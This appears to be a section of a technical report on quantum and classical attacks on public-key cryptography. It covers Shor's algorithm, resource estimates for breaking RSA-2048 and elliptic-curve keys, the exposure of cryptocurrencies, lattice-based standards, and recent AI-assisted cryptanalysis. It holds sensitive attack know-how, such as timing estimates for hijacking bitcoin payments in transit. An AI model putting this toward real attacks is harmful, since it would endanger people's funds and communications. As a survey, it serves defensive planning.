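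| Likely result c | Simple fraction near c/512 | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 85 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 171 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 256 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 341 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 427 | 5/6 | 6 |

The result 85 comes up about 11% of the time, against 0.2% if all 512 results were equally likely.

A classical computer finds the simple fraction with continued fractions, by repeatedly splitting off the whole part of a number and inverting what is left. For 85/512, it starts with 512/85 = 6 + 2/85. Dropping the 2/85 gives 1/6. One more step gives 42/253, but the period cannot be larger than N, so the candidate is 6. The computer then checks that 2⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For the result 171, the fraction 2/6 reduces to 1/3, so the candidate is 3. This fails the check because 2³ leaves remainder 8, so the quantum computer runs the circuit again.

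The exponent register needs about N² values because two different fractions with denominators below N can be as little as 1/N² apart. For a 2048-bit number, Shor's original version therefore needs about 4,096 exponent qubits, though later versions need far fewer.

### Elliptic-curve keys

An elliptic curve here is the set of whole-number solutions, modulo a large prime, to an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, which Bitcoin uses. A rule for "adding" two points on the curve gives a third. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dP, the sum of d copies of a standard point P. Computing Q from d is fast, but recovering d from Q, which is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve with the best known classical methods.

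Shor's algorithm evaluates a function of two numbers:

f(a, b) = aP − bQ = (a − bd)P

The function's value stays the same when a increases by d and b increases by 1, so it has a two-dimensional period, (d, 1), which contains the private key d. A Fourier transform on both registers gives a pair (u, v) for which ud + v is a multiple of q, the number of points that P generates. One run is nearly always enough to find d. For example, if q = 7 and the result is (2, 1), then 2d + 1 is a multiple of 7, so d = 3.

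### How the cost grows with the key

The number field sieve takes, to leading order,

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor N. This grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial. Shor's original algorithm takes about n³ steps for an n-bit number. The table sets the sieve against the quantum circuits that Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, designed for keys of different lengths. The last column uses only the leading term above.

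| RSA key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Classical work, compared with 2048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 742 | 1.1 billion | One billionth |
| 2048 bits | 1,399 | 6.5 billion | 1 |
| 4096 bits | 2,692 | 40 billion | 800 billion times |
| 8192 bits | 5,261 | 270 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ times |

Longer RSA keys are a poor defense against quantum computers, because doubling the key from 2048 to 4096 bits puts it much further out of reach of classical computers but requires only about six times as many gates on a quantum computer.

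Elliptic-curve keys are even more vulnerable to quantum computers than RSA keys. Classical attacks on them are so slow that designers could make the keys short, and shorter keys can be broken with smaller quantum circuits. A 256-bit curve is harder to break classically than RSA-2048, but a quantum computer could break it with 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, roughly a hundredth as many as RSA-2048 would require.

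### What a real attack would take

Turning gate counts into physical qubits and days requires assumptions about hardware, and most people who publish such estimates work for companies with a stake in the answer. Craig Gidney, who wrote the 2025 paper, works at Google, which builds superconducting machines. He also co-wrote *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) and the elliptic-curve estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). One co-author of the elliptic-curve paper works at the Ethereum Foundation, whose cryptocurrency relies on elliptic curves. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) present a design from their own company, Iceberg Quantum. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues,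 2026) has nine authors, all with positions at Oratomic, which works on neutral-atom machines. Pappalardo and most of his co-authors work at Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits, a superconducting type that resists one of the two main kinds of error.

In the table, a cycle is one round of the measurements that detect errors. Qubit-days are the number of qubits multiplied by the runtime in days, which makes it easier to see when a machine uses fewer qubits only by running for longer.

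| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Runtime | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Flat grid, links between neighbors only, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 4.5 million | Same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 million | Same error rate and cycle, but with longer links |
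| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Under 8,000 | Same as Gidney |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 3.2 million | Movable atoms, about 0.07% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Same, gates in parallel | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle, untested parallel operations |
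| Same, gates in parallel | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | Same as the row above |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits, no bit flips, 0.05% phase flips, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Same | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 1,300 | Same as the row above |

In Gidney's 2025 estimate, the attack needs 22 times fewer qubits than in the 2019 estimate, on the same assumed hardware. But it takes 15 times longer, so the total in qubit-days falls by only a third. Gidney rounds his figures up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack.

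Much of the saving in qubits comes from changes to the arithmetic. The 2019 circuit stored numbers as long as N itself and needed about 6,200 logical qubits. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to compute with remainders modulo many small primes and keep only an approximate result. The function is then only roughly periodic, which is enough for the Fourier transform. Their method took 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, about twice the 2019 figure. He also packed idle logical qubits more densely, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352, and used a more compact way of making magic states. Each run of the circuit takes 12 hours and reveals only part of the answer, so an attack takes about nine runs.

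The next tenfold reduction, in the Pinnacle design, depends on different hardware. The surface code, the standard error-correcting code for a flat grid, uses more than 1,100 physical qubits per logical qubit at a code distance of 24. The codes that Webster and colleagues chose use about 100 at the same distance, including the qubits needed to compute with them, but they require links between qubits that are not neighbors. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need ten links, that nobody has simulated these codes extensively, and that the codes lack efficient decoders. Babbush and colleagues are at Google, a competitor, but others can check these specific objections. The design also needs many more qubits on slower hardware. With a 1-millisecond cycle and 0.1% errors, factoring RSA-2048 in a month would take 9.5 million qubits.

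Neutral atoms avoid the wiring problem because lasers can move them next to one another. The largest code that Cain and colleagues use stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms. Neutral-atom machines are slower, however. Cain and colleagues assume a cycle a thousand times longer than a superconducting machine's, which is still shorter than the several milliseconds in recent experiments. Their smallest machines run Toffoli gates one at a time, while the 10-day and 97-day figures assume machines that can run 130 and 1,160 of these gates at once, respectively. They describe these estimates as preliminary. In their abstract they write "just a few days" for the elliptic curve, but their calculation gives 10.

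The cat-qubit estimate has the smallest qubit total for RSA-2048, and almost all of its improvement over Gidney's estimate comes from the qubits rather than the algorithm. Its circuit is adapted from his, with about the same number of logical qubits and slightly more Toffoli gates. A cat qubit stores its state in oscillations of an electromagnetic field, and adding photons to the field makes bit flips (0 to 1 or the reverse) exponentially rarer. If bit flips never happen, the error-correcting code only has to correct phase flips, which change the sign between the amplitudes. The estimate requires a qubit to last about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With a bit flip about once an hour, the attack would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

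Google's elliptic-curve estimate is the clearest case of progress in algorithms alone. It assumes the same hardware as Gidney's estimate, and its circuits use either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier circuits used either over 100 billion gates or about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits.

The estimate of about a million superconducting qubits for breaking RSA-2048 relies on the best understood error correction. Each of the much smaller estimates depends on something nobody has yet shown to work at scale. A superintelligence could probably improve the circuits and error-correcting codes further, as human researchers have done repeatedly, but it would still need a machine far beyond any that exists.

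Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test, computing a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime. They estimate that this would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Classical computers can already solve this problem, but solving it on a quantum computer would exercise every part of the RSA-2048 circuit, which factoring a 128-bit number would not.

### What an attacker could do

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. A medical record or diplomatic message that has to stay secret for 20 years is at risk if such a machine arrives within that time, even if everyone has changed their encryption by then. Early attackers would have to choose their targets, because a single machine running nonstop could break only about 70 RSA-2048 keys a year by Gidney's estimate, or about 25,000 elliptic-curve keys by Google's.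 Many connections create a new key for every session, and each of those sessions would need its own attack.

Forged signatures matter only while somebody still trusts the key, so replacing keys in time prevents the harm. But one key can protect many devices. Babbush and colleagues list software and firmware updates, electronic passports, website connections and remote access to cloud servers among the systems that rely on elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with the signing key for an update could make malicious software look genuine to every device that trusts the key.

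Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed because a single forged signature can move money and no bank can reverse the payment. How much an attacker could steal depends on the speed of the machine:

- **Keys already public.** Some old bitcoin outputs display their public keys permanently, so even a slow machine could attack them. Outputs of this type hold over 1.7 million bitcoin. Including other types, up to 2.3 million may be both vulnerable and dormant, and nobody can move coins to safety if their owners have lost the keys.
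- **Payments in transit.** Most other bitcoin addresses reveal the public key only when the owner spends from them. An attacker then has until the network records the payment, which takes 10 minutes on average. Half of the quantum computation does not depend on the key, so a machine could do that half in advance and finish in about 9 minutes. Since bitcoin blocks arrive at random intervals, it would beat the next block about 40% of the time. Ethereum records payments in about 12 seconds, which is too fast for this attack on any of the machines in the table.
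- **Shared settings.** Some systems depend on fixed public numbers whose secret origin a quantum computer could recover once. After that, an ordinary computer could exploit the secret again and again. Bitcoin has no such weakness, but part of Ethereum and the privacy service Tornado Cash do.

Attacks on payments in transit would probably require superconducting, photonic or silicon machines. To finish such an attack in 9 minutes, a quantum computer would have to make about half a million magic states a second. Babbush and colleagues calculate that making them that fast would take 25,000 qubits with a 1-microsecond cycle, but 2.5 million with a 100-microsecond cycle.

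### Google's withheld circuits

Researchers have traditionally published such circuits in full, as Gidney did for RSA in 2025. For the elliptic-curve estimate, Babbush and colleagues instead released a zero-knowledge proof that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve for most inputs. Adding points is the part of the attack that takes the most computation. The proof convinces readers that the circuit exists without revealing it. It covers a program that tested the circuit on 9,000 random inputs. The program derived those inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody could choose them to hide its mistakes. A circuit that was wrong on even 1% of inputs would almost certainly have failed the test.

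Babbush and colleagues compare their decision to the usual practice with software flaws, where researchers give the maker time to fix the software before publishing the details. Replacing cryptography takes years, so they think a long delay is reasonable. They still published their estimate of the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate those resources may put off switching to post-quantum cryptography.

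Critics of withholding details appeal to an old principle in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Babbush and colleagues concede that estimates without supporting data can seem unscientific, and note that Aaronson has argued at different times for total secrecy and for full openness. The proof supports the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, but not the half-million physical qubits or the runtime, which depend on assumptions about hardware. Other researchers also can't study the circuit to improve it or to calculate how it would run on a different machine. Anyone able to build a quantum computer with half a million qubits could presumably also hire people to design the circuit.

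Google's secrecy seems to have gained little time. In October 2026, seven months later, Pappalardo and colleagues openly described their own elliptic-curve circuits. One uses 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million Toffoli gates, which is fewer gates than either of Google's secret circuits. Others have worked on the same task in a public contest called ECDSA.Fail.

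## Whether lattice-based and hash-based cryptography resists quantum attack

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces factoring and discrete logarithms with problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. Most of the new systems use lattices, and one signature standard uses only hash functions. Nobody has proved any of them secure, and in 2026 AI systems found better attacks on some lattice problems.

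### Short vectors and noisy equations

A lattice is an endless, regular grid of points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of all the points reached by adding and subtracting copies of (3, 2) and (1, 4), which form a basis of the lattice. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the lattice point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself. In this example, it is (3, 2) − (1, 4) = (2, −2). The vectors (26, 34) and (15, 20) form another basis of the same lattice, but the answer is harder to see from them because it is 7 × (26, 34) − 12 × (15, 20). The problem is still easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions every known method for general lattices takes exponential time.

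Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, hides a short vector in a set of equations. Suppose that x and y are secret whole numbers, that all arithmetic is modulo 17, and that an attacker sees

5x + 2y ≈ 5

11x + 7y ≈ 4

3x + 14y ≈ 2

8x + 6y ≈ 2

where each right-hand side may be off by 1. Without the errors, school algebra would give the answer from two equations. Treating the top two as exact gives x = 6 and y = 13, which misses the next equation by 6. The secret is x = 4 and y = 9, the only pair that comes within 1 of all four. One can find it by trying all 289 pairs, but not when there are hundreds of unknowns. Algebra fails because eliminating each unknown multiplies the errors and adds them together, until they swamp the answer.

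The possible values of the four left-hand sides, with any multiples of 17 added, form a four-dimensional lattice. The secret corresponds to the lattice point (4, 5, 2, 1), and the published numbers (5, 4, 2, 2) are only √3 away from it. Finding the nearest lattice point therefore reveals the secret. Adding one more dimension, a standard technique, turns this into a search for a short vector.

### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

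The same four equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up some of them, for example 5x + 2y ≈ 5 and 3x + 14y ≈ 2, which gives 8x + 16y ≈ 7. For a 0, the sender transmits 8, 16 and 7. For a 1, the sender first adds 8, about half of 17, to the last number, which makes it 15. The owner of the key, who knows x and y, calculates that 8x + 16y is exactly 6. The difference, 15 − 6 = 9, is much closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

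ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on encryption keys, does this on a larger scale. *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (2026) describes the public key as a table A and a list t = As + e, where s is the secret and e the errors. In ML-KEM-768, the middle version, s holds 768 numbers from −2 to 2 and the modulus is 3329.

The entries of A are polynomials with 256 coefficients, multiplied under the rule X²⁵⁶ = −1. Multiplying by X moves every coefficient up one place and changes the sign of the one that wraps around, so 256 numbers describe a 256-by-256 block of equations. This saves space and time. The secret consists of two, three or four polynomials, depending on the security level, and the number of polynomials is called the rank. Cryptographers call lattices with this extra symmetry module lattices, or structured lattices.

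ML-DSA, the matching signature standard, also has a key of the form t = As + e. The signer picks a random short list y, computes Ay, and hashes a rounded version of it together with the message to get a challenge c. The signature contains c and z = y + cs. If z is large enough to reveal something about s, the signer starts again. Anyone can check that z is short and that Az − ct rounds to the value that went into the hash. A forger without s would have to find a short z that fits, which is again a short-vector problem. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes long, according to *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), while an elliptic-curve signature is about 64.

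### Why Shor's method does not carry over

Shor's algorithm finds an unknown period, but in lattice-based cryptography, the public key already describes the whole repeating pattern. The hard part for the attacker is finding a short vector in that pattern.

Regev nevertheless found a link in 2002 to the hidden subgroup problem for the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, which mathematicians call the dihedral group. His quantum procedure prepares a superposition of lattice points, divides space into boxes and measures which box the points are in. With suitable boxes, this often leaves a pair of points whose difference is the short vector. As Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, set out the task, the attacker has many states of the form

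(|0, x⟩ + |1, x + s⟩)/√2

with addition modulo some large N, and has to find s. The number x is random and different each time.

A Fourier transform gets rid of x, as in Simon's algorithm, and leaves a single qubit together with a random but known number k:

(|0⟩ + e^(2πiks/N)|1⟩)/√2

In Simon's problem, the factor before |1⟩ is always 1 or −1, and a Hadamard gate distinguishes the two with certainty. Here the factor can be a complex number at any angle, so a measurement gives one bit that depends only weakly on s. When k = N/2, the factor is 1 if s is even and −1 if s is odd, so a measurement reveals which it is, but a random k equals N/2 only once in N tries on average.

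Greg Kuperberg's algorithm produces the lucky case by repeatedly merging pairs of qubits. Each merger yields one qubit whose k is either the sum or the difference of the old values, each with probability ½. If the old values end in the same bits, their difference has zeros in those positions. If N has m bits and each stage clears about √m bits of k, the algorithm needs about √m stages and a stock of roughly 2^√m qubits, up to a constant in the exponent. This number is subexponential, meaning it grows far more slowly than 2^m, but it still grows faster than any polynomial in m.

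However, Regev's reduction packs an n-dimensional vector into one number s of about n² bits. The running time is exponential in the square root of that length, which is about n, and Bai and colleagues note that this does not improve on classical algorithms. Some of the states are also faulty, because a wall between boxes can separate the two points, and Kuperberg's algorithm does not tolerate such faults. Bai and colleagues have a much faster algorithm for a variant where each state combines more than two points, but it does not affect LWE at standard settings.

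Researchers keep claiming to have overcome these obstacles. In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with relatively small errors. It would have been the first efficient quantum attack on general lattices, though it would not have broken ML-KEM, whose errors are larger relative to its modulus. Within about a week, other researchers found a mistake in one of the last steps that Chen could not repair, and he withdrew the claim. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), Bruce Schneier called this a success for peer review but asked readers to imagine that nobody had yet noticed the mistake. *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a replacement for the final phase of Chen's algorithm. The proposal had gone through six revisions by January 2026 and has not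 changed the experts' view of lattices.

On July 31, 2026, Daniel Simon circulated a draft that claimed to solve the dihedral problem in polynomial time. About two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution, according to the security company Keyfactor. An attack claimed in May to break ML-KEM directly had failed because the object it computed did not depend on the secret key, according to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026). *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which assumptions would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for the dihedral problem.

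### What quantum search adds to lattice attacks

The best known attacks on ML-KEM at its actual key sizes use sieving. A sieve starts with a list of lattice vectors, adds and subtracts them in pairs, and keeps the results that are shorter. After enough rounds, the list should contain a shortest vector, as *On the practicality of quantum sieving algorithms for the shortest vector problem* (2024) explains. The list needs about 2^(0.2075d) vectors in d dimensions, because with a smaller list too few pairs would produce shorter vectors.

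Comparing every vector with every other takes the square of the number of vectors, or 2^(0.415d) steps, where d is the lattice's dimension. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in Lattices Faster Using Quantum Search* (2013) showed that Grover's algorithm, which can search for each vector's partner in the square root of the time, lowers the exponent to about 0.312d. Sorting the vectors by direction and comparing each one only with likely partners then lowered the classical exponent to 0.292d, which left less for quantum search to speed up. Chailloux and Loyer lowered the quantum exponent to 0.257d in *Lattice sieving via quantum random walks* (2021), and Xavier Bonnetain and colleagues lowered it to 0.2563d in 2023.

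An attacker runs the sieve repeatedly on smaller blocks of the lattice. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, these blocks need about 400 dimensions.

| Sieve | Exponent | Steps at d = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, all pairs | 0.415d | 2¹⁶⁶ |
| The same with Grover's algorithm | 0.312d | 2¹²⁵ |
| Best classical | 0.292d | 2¹¹⁷ |
| Best quantum before 2021 | 0.265d | 2¹⁰⁶ |
| Quantum walk | 0.257d | 2¹⁰³ |

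These figures leave out all overheads. The quantum computer saves a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, but a 170-microsecond Toffoli gate is slower than a classical operation by a larger factor. The quantum computer also has to look up entries in superposition from a list of about 2⁸³ vectors, roughly 10²⁵, and nobody has built a quantum memory anywhere near that size. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2025) combines vectors in threes, which requires a shorter list, and lowers the quantum exponent for that method from 0.3098 to 0.2846, or about 2¹¹⁴ steps at d = 400. In practice, quantum search adds little or nothing here.

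The classical figure has not changed much either. It long rested on an assumption about how the vectors spread out, and *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (2026) now claims a proof of it for random lattices. The best exponent proven for all lattices fell in several steps during 2026, reaching n/2 in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in $2^{n/2+o(n)}$ Time* (2026), but this is still well above what attackers expect to achieve in practice.

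### Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits the symmetry of module lattices. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased versions of the company's Claude models found the algorithm, and that the company also published machine-checked proofs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of researchers, published its assessment the same day. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the panel as 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Several members had seen the results two weeks earlier.

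According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time for polynomials with n coefficients and rank k is about

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, only slightly worse than polynomial. Doubling n roughly doubles the exponent of a sieving attack, but raises (log₂ n)² only from 64 to 81 when n goes from 256 to 512.

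CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 2⁶⁴ at n = 256 because it leaves out the rank and other terms. Both standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank while n stays at 256, and the attack's running time grows exponentially in a polynomial of the rank. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's view that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve how the running time grows with the rank.

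Earlier work had hinted that structure might be a weakness. Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song had described a polynomial-time quantum attack on Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data, which in its standard form uses the same polynomials with lattices of rank 1. The new result extends the danger, in principle, to higher ranks. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a founder of a cryptocurrency firm calling the result a "nothingburger", a description that is fair for anyone using ML-KEM this year but too dismissive of the mathematics. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and Anthropic says its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen.

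The findings were more reassuring for unstructured lattices. Anthropic said it had found no improved quantum attack on them and no improved classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Its other papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

### Schemes that ordinary computers broke

Ordinary computers have broken several post-quantum candidates. SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, had reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US standards institute NIST. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used extra points that its protocol required users to publish, and a theorem from the 1990s that specialists in this area had not thought to apply. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist among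 the signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop.

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, lasted until July 2026. Forging a HAWK signature meant finding a hidden rotation that turns one module lattice into another, a problem discussed in Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a much faster attack. The model worked semi-autonomously for about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack uses a previously unnoticed symmetry and recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small challenge version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers could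 have restored its security with larger keys, but it would then have lost to its competitors, so they withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

### Ciphers and hashes

Public-key methods only set up a connection. A symmetric cipher such as AES then encrypts the data with a key that both sides share, and hash functions such as SHA-256 turn any message into a short fingerprint. The designers of these ciphers and hash functions try to avoid any structure that an attacker could exploit. If they succeed, a quantum attacker has to rely on Grover's algorithm, the best possible black-box search.

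| Target | Classical steps | Quantum steps |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁴ |
| AES-256 key | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Message with a given SHA-256 hash | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Any two messages with the same SHA-256 hash | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵ |

AES-128 has more security against a quantum computer than the 64 bits people often infer from the top row. The rounds have to run in sequence, so a single machine would need about 460,000 years even at a microsecond per round. The speedup from adding machines grows only as the square root of their number, so finishing in a year would take about 2 × 10¹¹ of them.

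If an attacker has time for only D rounds in a row, searching N keys takes about N/D² machines and N/D rounds in total. With D = 2⁴⁰, AES-128 needs 2⁴⁸ machines and 2⁸⁸ rounds. NIST included such a limit in its 2016 call for proposals, with values between 2⁴⁰ and 2⁹⁶ gates in sequence. AES-256 would survive even a perfect machine, because at a nanosecond per round, the 2¹²⁸ rounds needed would take about 10²² years.

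The quantum attack in the bottom row is less of a threat than it looks. To find two messages with the same hash, it needs about 2⁸⁵ stored hash values that it can look up in superposition, and classical machines with that much hardware could find them about as well.

A superintelligence could look for a flaw in the cipher itself. SC Media reports that Claude Mythos Preview made an existing attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires an impractical number of chosen messages and does not break the full cipher.

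### Signatures from hashes alone

Leslie Lamport showed in the 1970s that a hash function is enough to build a signature scheme. The signer generates two random secret strings for each of the 256 bits of a message's hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. To change the message, a forger has to supply a string that the signer did not reveal, which means inverting the hash function.

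Each such key can safely sign only one message, since a second signature would reveal more strings. SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, avoids this limit by using an enormous tree of keys. The signer hashes keys together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash at the top depends on every key below it. Each signature uses keys from a fresh, practically random place in the tree and includes the hashes that connect them to the top. In the smallest version the public key is only 32 bytes, but signatures are 7,856 bytes or more.

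SLH-DSA's signatures are large, but its security rests on the weakest assumption available. Any secure signature scheme requires functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Other schemes also need some algebraic problem to be hard. They hash the message before signing it, so a bad enough failure of the hash function would break them too. According to The Block, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said that Anthropic's results vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hashes alone.

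However, hashes cannot replace ML-KEM. Two strangers who want to agree on a secret over an open line need a problem with a trapdoor, which only the owner of a private key can solve. As far as anyone knows, trapdoors require the kind of structure that attackers look for.

### What a stronger mathematician might find

Lattice-based cryptography is considered secure because nobody has published a fast algorithm for the problems it relies on. Blanc and colleagues write that these problems appear resistant to both quantum and classical algorithms despite decades of effort. The evidence that they are hard is weaker than the evidence for NP-complete problems. Cryptography needs only approximate versions of the shortest vector problem, and Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved that an approximate version has short proofs for both yes and no answers. Such a problem is very unlikely to be NP-complete, so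 a fast algorithm for it would not have the sweeping consequences that make theorists doubt a fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems.

Regev proved that, with suitable parameters, an algorithm that solves typical random instances of learning with errors (LWE) would yield a quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of some lattice problems. So ordinary keys should be hard to break if those hardest instances are hard for quantum computers. The theorem doesn't prove that they are, and it offers little guidance on particular key sizes.

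A superintelligence might well not need a quantum computer to break these systems. SIKE and HAWK were both broken on ordinary computers once somebody combined known mathematics in a new way. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfying formulas with three variables in each condition takes exponential time. Independent experts were to check the proof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. CIRG already mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that build on this result and take slightly less than exponential time, although it describes the best previously known attacks on the standards as far from practical.

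Quantum hardware would matter most if somebody removed the heavy dependence on rank from Anthropic's algorithm and nobody found a classical counterpart. ML-KEM would then be vulnerable to quantum computers, as RSA is now. There is no comparable sign of a quantum advantage against unstructured lattices, and even a very good quantum computer would add almost nothing to attacks on AES-256 and hash-based signatures.

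### Standards and deadlines

NIST's answer to this uncertainty is to standardize systems that rest on different problems.

| Standard | Use | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices | Final since 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Final since 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Signatures | Hash functions | Final since 2024 |
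| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Not yet final |
| HQC | Agreeing on keys | Error-correcting codes | Chosen in March 2025, not yet final |

HQC is the backup in case lattice-based cryptography is broken. Its security relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a code that looks random, a problem that resembles LWE with bits instead of larger numbers. According to the early 2025 notes *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, Germany's security agency also recommended FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, for the most cautious users.

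ML-KEM already protects much traffic. Most web servers and browsers support it, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Post-quantum signatures are spreading more slowly because only encryption is exposed to attackers who record data now and decrypt it later. Many connections use a hybrid, which derives the session key from both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange. As *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) explains, the connection stays secure as long as either one remains unbroken. A hybrid would therefore withstand a break like SIKE's, but not an attacker with both a quantum computer and a better lattice algorithm.

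According to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves by 2030. NIST's 2024 draft plan would disallow them after 2035. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to adopt the new standards "immediately". Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the agency in urging a fast move. CIRG gives the same advice, because breaking RSA and elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It also recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids that combine systems with different foundations, and software that lets operators replace a broken scheme quickly.

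## Quantum simulation of molecules and materials

Feynman wanted a quantum computer to simulate physics, and researchers still name chemistry more often than almost any other peaceful use of one. Electrons obey quantum mechanics, so a machine that runs on the same rules might predict how molecules behave without the approximations chemists rely on now. The case for quantum computers is strong for predicting how a quantum system changes over time. Chemists more often want to know the lowest energy a molecule can have, and researchers disagree about whether quantum computers have a large advantage in finding it. In 2026 a group using only classical computers reached an answer for the best-known test case.

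### Why exact simulation grows exponentially

An orbital is a pattern that an electron can occupy around the atoms of a molecule. It holds at most two electrons, one of each spin, so it can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold both. A model with N orbitals therefore allows 4ᴺ arrangements of electrons, and a general quantum state has an amplitude for each.

| Orbitals | Qubits needed | Amplitudes | Amplitudes if the orbitals are half full |
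|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
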